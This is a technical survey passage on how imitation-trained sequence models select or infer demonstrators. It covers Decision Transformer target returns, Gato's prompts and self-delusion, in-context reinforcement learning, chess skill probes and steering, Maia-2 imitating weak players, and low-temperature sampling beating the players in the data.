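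In *Training Generalist Agents with Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Xu and Lee (2022) come close to describing demonstrator selection when they write that the model can play at a "desired level of competency" and achieve any return in the range seen during training. The published scores don't test this claim, because they all come from requests tilted toward high returns. Tanaka and colleagues and Yang and Zhang found that single-task models responded weakly to the requested return, which is a reason to doubt it. Xu and Lee also found that the model's attention concentrated on the player's character and other objects on the screen, but this gives little evidence of whether the network represents the stage of training. A probe could test for that, since the recordings are stored by stage.

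### An archive without experts

If the model depends on selecting good players, it should perform worse when the archive has none. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) tested this on 40 of the games by keeping only the first 20% of each recording. Lee and colleagues had struggled to get good results from Q-learning, so the paper also replaced the Q-learning network with a more suitable one.

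| Training data | Score of the data | Return conditioning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole training runs | 93.5% | 111.8% | 114.1% |
| First 20% only | 51% | 30.6% | 77.8% |

The two methods scored nearly the same when the archive included expert play. Without it, return conditioning lost almost three-quarters of its score and Q-learning lost about a third. Q-learning can combine useful pieces of mediocre episodes, as in the mazes, so it depends much less than return conditioning on someone having played well.

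Return conditioning scored well below even the average of its data, so the lack of experts doesn't fully explain the result. A faithful copy of the early players should have come closer to 51%. Both the smaller archive and the use of targets that no early player reached may have contributed.

In *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2024) also used 10 million steps per game, but they drew them at random from whole training runs, so their small archive still included experts. On 15 games, return conditioning scored 49.8%, plain cloning 32.9% and the improved Q-learning 42.0%. The games and training budgets differ from those of the earlier study, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but return conditioning beat Q-learning when the small archive contained experts and lost badly when it did not.

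Elastic Decision Transformer, which varies the length of its history to help with stitching, scored 50.2%, almost the same as the original. Cheng and colleagues' own agent, JOWA, scored 78.9%. It learns action values together with a model of how each game responds, then simulates a few promising actions two steps ahead before it acts. Without this planning, JOWA scored 50.8%, about the same as return conditioning. Most of its advantage thus came from planning during play, which requires neither a target return nor a demonstrator to copy.

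### Choosing target returns for each game

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model imitates mediocre play if its target return is too low and goes outside its training data if the target is too high. Several methods predict the target instead of having a person choose it. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes two: Autotuned Decision Transformer, which derives the target from learned values, and Reinformer, which trains a model to estimate a suitable return. The notification system in *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* predicts quantiles of the return, so a user can ask for a result in the top tenth, for example, without knowing what return that requires.

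Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, applied this idea to Lee and colleagues' published model without retraining it. They identified two problems with the original tilt. First, it uses the same curve for every game, although many games have no recorded episode with a return near 100. In two games they examined, it could produce target returns of 60 to 100 that never occurred in the data. Second, the model's forecasts could be poor. In Breakout, for example, they were skewed toward lower returns than the recordings contained.

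To solve the first problem, they labeled the last 10% of a DQN agent's episodes as expert and counted how often each return came from that group:

P(expert | R) = expert episodes with return R / all episodes with return R

This fraction replaces the exponential. It comes close to selecting demonstrators explicitly, because an episode counts as expert if the agent played it late in training, whatever its return. Multiplying the fraction at each return by that return's overall frequency gives the distribution of returns that late-stage players earned. In Amidar, the fraction peaked at a middling return and then fell, so a middling return was a better sign of a late-stage player than the highest returns were.

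To address the second problem, the program compares the model's forecasts over the first 20 steps with the recorded frequencies. The more they disagree, the more weight it gives to the frequencies from then on. The frequencies are for whole-episode returns, so late in a game they may bias the program toward a target higher than the return still available.

With both changes, the score on 39 games rose from 135% to 173% of human performance. Scores rose by more than 10% in fourteen games and fell by more than 10% in four. The data-based expert label alone raised the overall score to 161%, while the forecast correction alone raised it only to 137%. Results varied widely within some games. In Krull, nearly all of the improvement came from the forecast correction.

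Tatematsu and Wachi changed only the requested return, so the network could already play better than it had under the original tilt toward high returns. Requesting the return that late-stage players typically earned worked better than always favoring the highest one. This favors the selection account, although realistic targets would also help a model that only reweights actions. Tatematsu and Wachi suggest that a similar method could request intermediate play, which would test selection more directly, but leave this to future work.

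### Many-game agents since then

Recent multi-game agents mostly don't use target returns. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (2026) lists several that learn by cloning or continued pretraining on recorded gameplay. One of them, *NitroGen* (2026), learned from 40,000 hours of public gameplay videos of more than 1,000 games, with the players' actions extracted automatically. On unseen games, its success rates were up to 52% higher than those of models trained from scratch. Some of the people in such videos probably play several games, so an archive like this could support the test of carried-over traits, which is impossible with the DQN recordings.

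*Player-1* (2026) starts with supervised training on 6,044 selected gameplay trajectories, then uses reinforcement learning across many games to improve on them through new experience. Lee and colleagues' tilt, by contrast, can only draw on behavior the network learned from the archive.

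## Gato: demonstration prompts and the agent's own actions

A user steers Multi-Game Decision Transformer through its target returns. Gato has no returns in its input, so the user gives it a demonstration instead. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained Gato, a single transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, on 604 tasks. It can play Atari games, control simulated robots, stack blocks with a real robot arm, caption images and chat.

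Gato turns all of this into tokens. Text becomes pieces of words from a vocabulary of 32,000, images become patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and a button press is already a whole number. Gato scales a continuous command, such as a joint torque, to between −1 and 1 and sorts it into one of 1,024 bins, each with its own token. Training is behavior cloning on all these sequences at once, with a loss that penalizes wrong predictions of text and actions but not of images or other observations. Because each bin has its own probability, Gato can give probability to two demonstrators' different movements, whereas Decision Transformer's squared loss pushes its prediction toward their average.

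### What a demonstration can select

Two simulated-robot tasks can share the same body, observations and controls and differ only in what the robot should do. Reed and colleagues therefore began a quarter of the training sequences with a prompt from an episode by the same source agent on the same task. Half of the prompts came from the end of an episode, which often shows the finished result and so acts as a goal. The rest came from random points. At test time, the default prompt is the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration.

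A model trained this way learns to continue as the agent in the prompt would. The prompt can therefore select a demonstrator when several agents have performed the same task, but in Gato's training data it mostly identifies the task. A single reinforcement-learning agent supplied the episodes for each Atari game, and a hand-written bot supplied those for BabyAI, a set of grid-world levels with written instructions. In these cases, the task already determines which agent the model should imitate.

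Many of these agents were still learning when Reed and colleagues recorded them, so early and late stages could count as different demonstrators. But the training data included only episodes with at least 80% of the expert return, defined as the agent's best average return over a window of a tenth of its episodes (or 1,000, if that was more). This filter removed the early, low-scoring stages, so a prompt lost most of the evidence it could give about skill. With the expert and novice from the earlier example, who choose correctly 90% and 10% of the time, one correct choice in the prompt makes it 90% likely that the demonstrator is the expert. If the filter leaves two stages that choose correctly 90% and 80% of the time, one correct choice makes it only 53% likely that the demonstrator is the better stage, and ten in a row make it only 76% likely.

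Real demonstrator selection is most likely to be found in the data from simulated walkers with different sets of limbs. Reed and colleagues trained agents from 30 random starts for each body, and such agents can reach similar returns with different gaits. A prompt could indicate which gait to continue, but none of the experiments tested whether Gato continues the gait in its prompt. A single agent supplied the episodes for all 254 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D navigation tasks. Unlike the DQN recordings, these episodes show the same agent in many tasks. Testing whether traits carry over between tasks requires such episodes, but it also requires a second agent on the same levels, and there wasn't one.

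Gato reached more than half of the expert's score on over 450 of the 604 tasks. A version trained only on Atari beat the average human in 44 of 51 games. In the other seven, the agents that supplied the data had also scored below the average human, as we would expect with a model that copies its demonstrators.

### Clusters, prompts and new tasks

Reed and colleagues looked for signs of the task in the network's activity. They took 100 episodes from each of 11 tasks, averaged the middle layer's activity over 128 tokens of each episode, and plotted the averages in two dimensions. Episodes of the same task clustered together, with related tasks nearby. Even a task held out of training, swinging up a pole on a cart, formed a cluster next to another simulated control task.

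The network therefore distinguishes tasks. But the averages include the observation tokens, so tasks that merely look different would also separate. The plot provides no evidence about demonstrators, because it doesn't compare two agents on one task.

In early tests on new environments, prompting Gato with a demonstration gave no significant improvement over no prompt. One reason is that the context window holds only 1,024 tokens and a single camera image can take more than a hundred, so a prompt may cover only a few moments. Reed and colleagues instead fine-tuned the network on demonstrations to adapt it to four held-out tasks. Pretraining on all the data gave the best results on the cart-pole task and a simulated assembly task, but on Atari's Boxing, a network with random starting weights did better.

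The clearest gain came on the real robot. Every stacking episode in Gato's training data showed a robot putting the red block on the blue one. Reed and colleagues used a 3D mouse to record 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took under three hours, and fine-tuned Gato on them along with some simulated examples. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a network trained from scratch on blue-on-green data succeeded in 1 of 200. It moved toward the blue block and occasionally placed it on the green one, but almost never left a stable stack.

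This resembles the proposal that a little post-training can do a lot because it draws on what a model has already learned. Here, the fine-tuning probably drew on a general ability to handle blocks, since no existing demonstrator had stacked blue on green and so there was none to select. A prompt can't explain the result, because Reed and colleagues cut the context to a single step on the real robot so that the model could keep up with 20 commands per second.

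In a related test, after 100 to 1,000 fine-tuning episodes, Gato learned to stack new shapes and outperformed the agent that supplied the demonstrations. This time the training included failed episodes and conditioned on the return. Only one agent supplied demonstrations, so the gain fits reweighting of actions better than selection among demonstrators.

### The prize and the frog

Gato's demonstration prompt comes from another agent. Once Gato starts to act, its context fills with its own actions, and the network processes them exactly as it would a demonstrator's. Ortega and colleagues explain why this is a mistake and call the result self-delusion.

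In their smallest example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. The model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

The model predicts as well as it could. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a 50% chance of holding the prize. When the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there, so the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

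Now the model has to choose a box itself. It picks box 1 half the time, and then draws the same conclusion from its own choice:

P(prize in box 1 | opened box 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

The model predicts a prize with certainty but finds a frog half the time. More recordings would not help, because the rule it learned is correct for the expert's choices, but its own choice contains no information about where the prize is.

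The repair is to treat the model's action as an intervention, meaning that the hidden facts did not influence it. Causal theory writes this as do(a). Let θ be the hidden fact and o the observation that follows the action. The two calculations are

own action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
own action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The second formula drops P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken this action if θ were true. The model then learns from the effects of its action but not from having chosen it, so the probability of a prize in box 1 stays at 50% until the model looks inside.

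Ortega and colleagues apply the same argument to goal conditioning. A user chooses a goal without knowing the hidden facts, but the model treats the request as evidence about those facts. In Paster's gambling task, for example, the model treated a request for a return of 1 as evidence that the slot machine would pay.

### Five slot machines

Self-delusion can keep a model from ever finding the right answer, even over many rounds. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model imitates this expert without information about which machine is best.

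Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. The expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best, but a loss would be only a third as likely. A model that counts both the play and the loss as evidence therefore doubles the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to each of the others, despite the loss. The table continues the calculation for further losses on machine 3.

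| Losses in a row on machine 3 | Chance it is best, own plays as evidence | Chance it is best, own plays as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

Every loss makes the deluded model more confident in the machine that lost.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays for each method. When the model's own plays counted as evidence, it settled on the best machine in one run and mostly played a wrong one in the other two. In the worst run, it played the same wrong machine 19 times and won only five times. When its plays counted as interventions instead, it was playing the best machine almost every time by the end of all three runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but the results agree with the calculation.

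*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) reports the same pattern, which it calls the "latching effect". In one problem, a learner trained offline picked an arm at random and repeated it indefinitely, while a learner trained on its own attempts matched the expert. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) finds that the expert's hidden knowledge matters more when the environment is very random or the expert is nearly deterministic. In the slot machine example, if the expert played the best machine 96% of the time and each of the others 1%, a single play of a machine would multiply the odds that it is the best by 96, and a loss would divide them by only 3.

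### Mistaking who is acting

The hidden fact can also be the demonstrator's identity, which in Gato's archive is nearly the same as the task. Suppose the agents for two tasks begin with identical observations, but the first agent moves left 90% of the time and the second moves right 90% of the time. The user wants the second task but gives no prompt. Half the time, the model's first move is to the left. Given that move, the model assigns 90% probability to the first agent, and 98.8% after another left move. It then continues with the wrong task, which it may perform well.

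Reed and colleagues recognize this risk and propose prompting as a remedy. If the prompt contains five moves to the right, the odds favor the right-hand agent by 59,049 to 1, and three stray moves to the left reduce them only to 81 to 1. Ortega and colleagues note that detailed observations protect a model in the same way. If the screen reveals the game, the model's own actions can do little to distort its guess about which game it is. The real robot avoided the problem completely because its network had a single-step context and never received its past actions.

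A demonstration prompt can't supply facts that change with each episode. The BabyAI bot planned its moves using extra information about the level, which a demonstration from another episode doesn't reveal. Gato still reached over 80% of the bot's score on nearly all these levels, so any harm from the missing information was limited.

When the demonstrators differ only in skill, the repair has a drawback. Suppose a prompt makes the expert 98.8% likely, and the model then makes two wrong choices. If the model treats these choices as evidence, the expert's probability falls to 50%, and the model's error rate rises from 11% to 50%. If it treats them as interventions, its error rate stays at 11%. Averaged over many episodes, both models make the same number of errors, but the one that treats its choices as evidence makes them in runs.

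Counting its own actions as evidence also lets a model keep to one player's style through an episode, as in the two-decision example, and perhaps lets a language model keep to one persona.

### Learning from the model's own attempts

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. The model predicts the expert's next action and then takes its own action. The expert, which knows the hidden fact, reveals the action it would have taken, and training penalizes the model for giving that action a low probability. After enough training, the model treats its past actions as interventions.

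This needs an expert who can respond during training, so recordings aren't enough. If the model opens box 2 when the recorded expert opened box 1, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in box 2 in that episode. The problem remains even if every possible sequence has been recorded.

Later methods rely on further assumptions about the hidden variable. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* analyzes when recordings are enough to determine the interventional policy, and gives an algorithm that provably converges to it without asking the expert. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) allows hidden variables that change during an episode and that even the expert only partly knows. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) covers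 the related case where the expert observes variables that the imitator does not.

Another remedy is to retrain the model on its own episodes, labeled with their true outcomes. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* with a 15-switch padlock. Their transformer learned from experts who knew the code. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, but the other five were random each time, so the model had to guess them. Because the experts were always right, the model treated its own guesses as correct too. Retraining on its own attempts, with failures marked as failures, made its expectations more accurate, cutting the measure of delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, but barely raised its success rate, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

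Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error, in which a conditioned model acts as though a less competent agent will choose its later moves. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next, and every other sequence loses. The demonstrators choose at random, so in eight games, on average, they win two of the four that start with a heart and one of the four that start with a diamond.

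A model asked for a win therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time. When it does, conditioning makes it choose diamonds for the rest of the game, and it always wins. Overall, it wins two-thirds of its games, though it could win all of them by always starting with a diamond. It falls short because its first move reflects how random players would continue, even though the model itself would continue much better.

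Each round of retraining on the model's own wins doubles the odds of a diamond, and the success rate rises from 67% to 75%, then 83%, then 90%. Douglas and colleagues prove that these rounds converge to an optimal policy if each episode either succeeds or fails and the original policy tried every action. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5, two rounds raised the average score of a model asked to win from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first.

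### Copying a learner

Gato's filter discarded the episodes in which its source agents were still learning. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, built a method that relies on such episodes. They ran a reinforcement-learning agent on each of many tasks and saved its whole learning history. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from a context that spans several episodes.

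The recorded agent keeps improving, so to predict its next action accurately, the model has to follow a slightly better policy than the one in the context. On a new task, the trained model improves from episode to episode although its weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

Laskin and colleagues compared Algorithm Distillation with a model that resembles Gato, trained only on expert episodes, but also receives rewards. In one test, Dark Room, an agent has to find an invisible goal. They prompted the models with episodes from different stages of a learner's training, from nearly random to nearly expert. The expert-trained model improved slightly, then stayed around the level of its prompt. Algorithm Distillation became nearly optimal from every starting point, and did so faster with better prompts.

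The expert-trained model had never trained on a weak player, so although it seems to have selected a demonstrator by skill, it probably did not. More likely, a weak player's episodes don't show where the goal is because they seldom reach it. The prompt would then still identify the task, but poorly.

In-context learning first appeared when the context was about as long as one episode, and nearly optimal learning needed a context of two to four episodes. A model trained this way copies the learner's progress from each stage to the next, so it does not settle on one stage.

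Imitating a learning agent should also reduce self-delusion. The recorded agent started with no information about the goal's location, so its early actions don't teach the model to treat its own early actions as evidence of where the goal is. This only partly solves the problem, because later in training the recorded agent's weights reflect episodes that no longer fit in the model's context. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) reports that the method can require thousands of reinforcement-learning runs, and that the ability to learn in context is unstable and can fade as training continues.

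### Labeling every state with the best action

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) separates the agent shown in the context from the agent the model learns to copy. Its Decision-Pretrained Transformer receives a current state and a set of recorded steps from a task, which may come from random play. It learns to predict the best action in that state, regardless of who produced the steps. Weak play in the context therefore doesn't make the model play weakly, provided that the steps contain enough information about the task.

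*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the model as inferring how probable each task is given the context, drawing one task from that distribution, and following the best policy for it. This is Thompson sampling again, but over tasks instead of demonstrators.

Lee, Xie and colleagues prove that an ideal model, with slightly modified training, behaves exactly like this provided that the actions in the training contexts depend only on what the context already shows, not on hidden knowledge of the task. P(a | θ) is then the same for every θ and cancels out of Bayes' rule, so the formulas for evidence and intervention give the same answer. If the contexts contained random plays of the five slot machines, the model would correctly lower the probability of machine 3 from 20% to 7.7% after a loss, without any special treatment of its own actions.

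They also trained a version on contexts that included expert play, which breaks the condition. This version behaved like a cautious rule that avoids poorly tested actions, and it did better when the test contexts also included expert play. It is reasonable to count actions as evidence when an expert took them.

In a larger Dark Room with goals absent from training, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer achieved an average return of 61.5 when given random episodes averaging 1.1 as context. Algorithm Distillation did worse with the same kind of data because it learns to improve on its context but not necessarily to act optimally. After training on two tasks, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer could also stitch together expert demonstrations of both to find a path that solved a third.

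The main drawback is that someone has to supply the best actions during training, though labels from an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent worked almost as well. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) covers this method and Algorithm Distillation in one theoretical framework, where they differ mainly in which algorithm supplies the actions to imitate.

### Gato's successors

Recent agents have applied both methods to much broader sets of tasks. *Vintix* (2025) used Algorithm Distillation across several domains. It could correct its own behavior until it matched its demonstrators on training tasks, but there was only preliminary evidence that it adapted to variations of those tasks.

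Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026), in *Vintix II*, switched to the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. They trained a model with 928 million parameters, slightly fewer than Gato has, on 209 tasks in ten domains, from robot hands to heating systems. To produce the contexts, they added varying amounts of noise to a skilled agent's actions, then labeled each recorded state with the action the skilled agent would have chosen.

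They tested the model on 46 held-out tasks with prompts of up to 2,500 demonstration steps. In four of the ten domains, it scored between 78% and 102% of the demonstrator's level. Demonstrations had not clearly helped Gato in new environments, but Gato's prompts often covered only a few steps. A 2,500-step prompt can hold 25 whole episodes of a robot-arm task. The held-out tasks came from the same ten domains as the training tasks, and the model they tested can't yet handle a wholly new domain.

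The prompt in *Vintix II* again selects a task more than a demonstrator. The program shuffles the recorded steps, which hides any habit of the demonstrator that depends on their order, and the model always learns to predict the skilled agent's action.

Polubarov and colleagues also found that the model's predicted actions became more concentrated as they lengthened the prompt from zero to 500 demonstration steps. The theory of task sampling implies this result, but it doesn't rule out self-delusion, since the deluded slot-machine player also becomes more certain. The noisy agents in the training contexts had already learned their tasks, so their actions probably reflect hidden knowledge, and the condition in the proof may not hold.

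Without a prompt, the model did about as well in eight domains but did worse on two sets of manipulation tasks. Self-delusion might contribute to this gap, but Polubarov and colleagues point to the model's limited ability to explore.

Other successors specify the task differently. RoboCat, a robot agent based on Gato, uses an image of the goal. *Game-TARS* (2025) criticizes Gato for needing different action tokens in different domains, and has its own agent use a keyboard and mouse in every game. SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions in 3D games, also uses a keyboard and mouse. Gato usually had one source agent per task, but the videos used to train *NitroGen* probably show many players of each popular game, so a clip of someone playing could identify the player as well as the game.

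## Chess models: inferring and changing a player's skill

Differences between demonstrators are easier to study in a chess archive than in Gato's, because the task is always the same. In Gato's archive, the task usually determined which agent to copy. Lichess, a free chess site, has published billions of games by players from beginners to grandmasters, along with their ratings. Elo and similar rating systems estimate strength from results, and a player who outrates an opponent by 200 points should win about 75% of the time.

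Chess also avoids two problems from the earlier cases. Luck plays a smaller part in the result because there are no dice. Both players see the whole board, so a demonstrator can't act on facts about the position that the model lacks. The main fact hidden from the model is who is playing. The models in this section learn to predict human moves, and training never rewards them for winning.

### A probe for skill

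In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small transformers on 16 million Lichess games. Each network is given only the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with no board, rules or ratings, and predicts the next character. The larger network, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level, about 1300 Elo. In a sample of 100 games, every game differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the network was not repeating memorized games.

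A beginner and an expert often play different moves from the same position, so an estimate of the player's skill would help the network predict the next move. To look for such an estimate, Karvonen trained a linear probe on the network's internal activity between turns 25 and 35 to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 88.6% on the smaller one.

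The same kind of probe was right 69.3% of the time on a network of the larger size with random weights, because even an untrained network preserves traces of its input text that a probe can learn to use. Only the trained network's advantage of 21 percentage points is evidence of something it learned. The task was also fairly easy because it excluded players rated between 1550 and 2050. When a probe had to estimate the exact rating, its average error was 150 rating points on the trained network and 215 on the random one.

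A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. To test whether it does, an experimenter has to change the internal representation and see whether the network's moves change.

Karvonen first did this with the position on the board. Probes could read the contents of each square from the network with 99.6% accuracy. Karvonen then erased one piece from the network's internal board, without changing the text of the game, and checked whether the network's next moves were legal on a board without that piece. 92% were legal, compared with 41% without the edit. The network therefore uses its internal board to choose moves.

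### Adding and subtracting skill

The test for skill used a skill vector. Karvonen averaged the network's activity over 2,000 games by high-rated players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by low-rated players. (Researchers build persona vectors for language models in much the same way.) The vector v is then added to the activity x at every step of a new game:

x′ = x + αv

A positive α should raise the level of play and a negative α should lower it. In each condition, Karvonen ran 5,000 games against Stockfish at its lowest level. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the win rates, counting a draw as half a win.

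| Network and start | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Larger, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Smaller, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The drop in performance after subtracting skill is weaker evidence than the improvement after adding it, because many changes can make a network play badly. Subtracting skill did not simply break the network, since more than 98% of its moves remained legal. The improvement is harder to explain as a side effect, because random damage seldom makes a network play better.

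Random openings cut the larger network's win rate from 69.6% to 16.7%, and adding the skill vector recovered half of the loss. Karvonen suggests that the network infers low skill from the random moves and plays at that level. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill, which supports this explanation. Some of the remaining loss may come from the unfamiliar positions.

This comes close to the test with a beginner's recent moves that was missing for Decision Transformer. There is evidence both that the history changes the model's internal estimate of the player's skill and that changing this estimate changes the model's play. This is good evidence that the model selects among demonstrators, at least by skill level, even though it never received a rating or a target return.

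In games from the normal starting position, adding skill helped only slightly. The average rating in the training data was 1690, which Karvonen thinks was already above the network's ability. If so, the network was imitating players at least as good as it could manage, and steering it toward better ones could improve its play very little.

### Asking Maia-2 for a weaker player

Maia-2 receives a player's skill as an input, whereas Karvonen's networks have to infer it. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained Maia-2, a single network, on 169 million Lichess games to predict a human's move from the current position and both players' ratings. It groups ratings into 11 bands, the highest starting at about 2000. Its input doesn't include earlier moves, so the requested rating and the position are its only evidence about the player.

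An earlier system, Maia, used a separate network for each rating level, and its predictions often changed erratically from one level to the next. The probability it assigned to the best move rose steadily with the rating in only 1% of positions, compared with 27% for Maia-2. Changing the player's rating changed Maia-2's predicted move up to 22% of the time, while changing the opponent's rating did so at most 6% of the time.

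Requesting a rating selects a demonstrator by design, because every training example is labeled with the skill level of the player who made the move. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied the open question of what happens to the network's knowledge of strong play when the user requests a weak player. They used 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating, switches to the best move at some higher rating, and never switches back. They define a blunder as a move that lowers the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

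If a player's knight can be taken for free, Maia-2 at a low rating might fail to represent the threat, or it might represent the threat and still predict a move that ignores it. To find out which, Jiao and colleagues defined 172 concepts that a program can check directly on the board. Most concern whether the piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. The rest cover threats to the king and queen, tactics such as forks and pins, and structural features such as connected rooks. In 93.6% of the positions, the low-rated move failed to deal with at least one concept that the high-rated move handled correctly.

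They trained a separate probe for each concept at each rating. Average accuracy was about 96% at every rating, and for a typical concept it varied by only about half a percentage point across ratings. Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others, and even those trained at the highest rating and tested at the lowest were about 93% accurate. Maia-2 therefore represents these concepts almost equally well, and in nearly the same form, whether it is imitating a beginner or an expert.

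This is less surprising given the network's design. The first part of Maia-2 processes the board without the ratings, which enter only in the two transformer blocks that follow. The concepts remain at low ratings, although those blocks could have discarded them.

The result may not extend to every kind of chess knowledge. Tang and colleagues also probed Maia-2 and found that Stockfish's evaluation of a position became easier to decode as the requested rating rose, while simpler facts, such as whether the player has two bishops, did not. An evaluation depends on what could happen over many moves, whereas the 172 concepts describe only the current board. When Maia-2 imitates a beginner, it may therefore still represent the simple facts but represent who is winning less accurately. Jiao and colleagues leave for future work the concepts that involve planning several moves ahead.

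### Recovering strong moves from weak play

A probe can't show that Maia-2 could act on these concepts at a low rating, so Jiao and colleagues also tried two interventions. First, they retrained only the output layer, which converts the network's final internal state into move probabilities and holds 8.2% of its parameters. They trained a separate copy of the layer for each of the 71 concepts that had enough examples, using the best move as the correct answer at every rating.

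The second intervention used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks Maia-2's internal activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Jiao and colleagues amplified the features most closely associated with the relevant concept, without changing Maia-2's weights. As a control, they amplified random features.

The table gives results for positions that were not used to train either intervention. The blunder rate covers only the ratings at which the original model did not yet reliably find the best move.

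| Intervention | Best move, below 1200 | Best move, 1800–1999 | Blunder rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 89.4% | 52.5% |
| Random features amplified | 16.3% | 89.4% | 47.3% |
| Concept features amplified | 42.7% | 90.7% | 32.1% |
| Output layer retrained | 82.8% | 91.2% | 8.0% |

The retrained layer can use only what the rest of the network provides, so the internal state at a low rating must contain enough information to find most of these moves. Jiao and colleagues also trained output layers only on internal states from the highest rating. At the lowest ratings, these layers still found the best move 80.0% of the time.

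Part of the gain may come from how the positions were chosen. In every example for a given concept, the best move deals with that concept, so a layer trained on threats to one square can improve by favoring moves that save the piece there. The layers did specialize, and at all but the lowest ratings they did worse than the original model on positions that involved other concepts.

The experiment also does not show where in the network Maia-2's weak play normally originates. Maia-2's original output layer is the same at every rating, so differences in skill must arise earlier, where the rating enters the network. Amplifying features acts closer to that stage. It recovered less of the lost skill, but it changed the accuracy of the concept probes by less than one percentage point, which suggests that it mainly changed how much the concepts influenced the move.

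Asking Maia-2 to imitate a weak player therefore limits its moves much more than its information about the board. This makes sense because representing a threat to a knight helps the network predict that a beginner will overlook the threat. Selecting a demonstrator can limit the network's performance to that demonstrator's level even though the network still has enough information to do better.

### Playing better than anyone in the data

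To test whether low-temperature sampling can lift a model above every player in its data, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers on Lichess games whose players were all rated below a fixed limit. They then varied the sampling temperature τ, which changes the probability of each move a as follows:

P_τ(a) ∝ P(a)^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always plays its most probable move. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. They exceeded these limits only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed its limit at all.

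Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement as a majority vote. Suppose three players, Ana, Ben and Cleo, supply equal amounts of data. Each is weak in a different position, where they find the best move only 10% of the time and make the same mistake the other 90%. In the other two positions, they find the best move 80% of the time and otherwise make varied mistakes.

| Chance of the best move | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Average |
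|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 10% | 80% | 80% | 57% |
| Position 2 | 80% | 10% | 80% | 57% |
| Position 3 | 80% | 80% | 10% | 57% |

Each player finds the best move 57% of the time overall, and so does a model that samples from the average of the players' move probabilities. In every position, the best move has an average probability of 57%, and the favorite mistake of the one player who is weak there has only 30%, so a model that always plays the most probable move always finds the best one.

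Selecting one player could not do this. A low-temperature copy of Ana would always be right in positions 2 and 3 but would always make her favorite mistake in position 1. The model does better because it combines the three players, so two outvote the third. Zhang and colleagues also prove that low temperature can make a model better than a single demonstrator who makes random errors, where there is no other demonstrator to select.

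Selection can even make the model play worse. Suppose the model plays the three positions in order and uses its own earlier moves as evidence of who is playing. After it finds the best moves in positions 1 and 2, Cleo is 80% likely, because she is the only player who usually gets both right. In position 3, her favorite mistake now has a probability of 72% and the best move only 24%, so the model makes a mistake that the vote among the players would have avoided.

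The vote also fails when players share a weakness. If Ana and Ben favored the same mistake in one position, the model would give that mistake a probability of 60% and the best move only 33%. Lowering the temperature to zero would then make the model always play the mistake.

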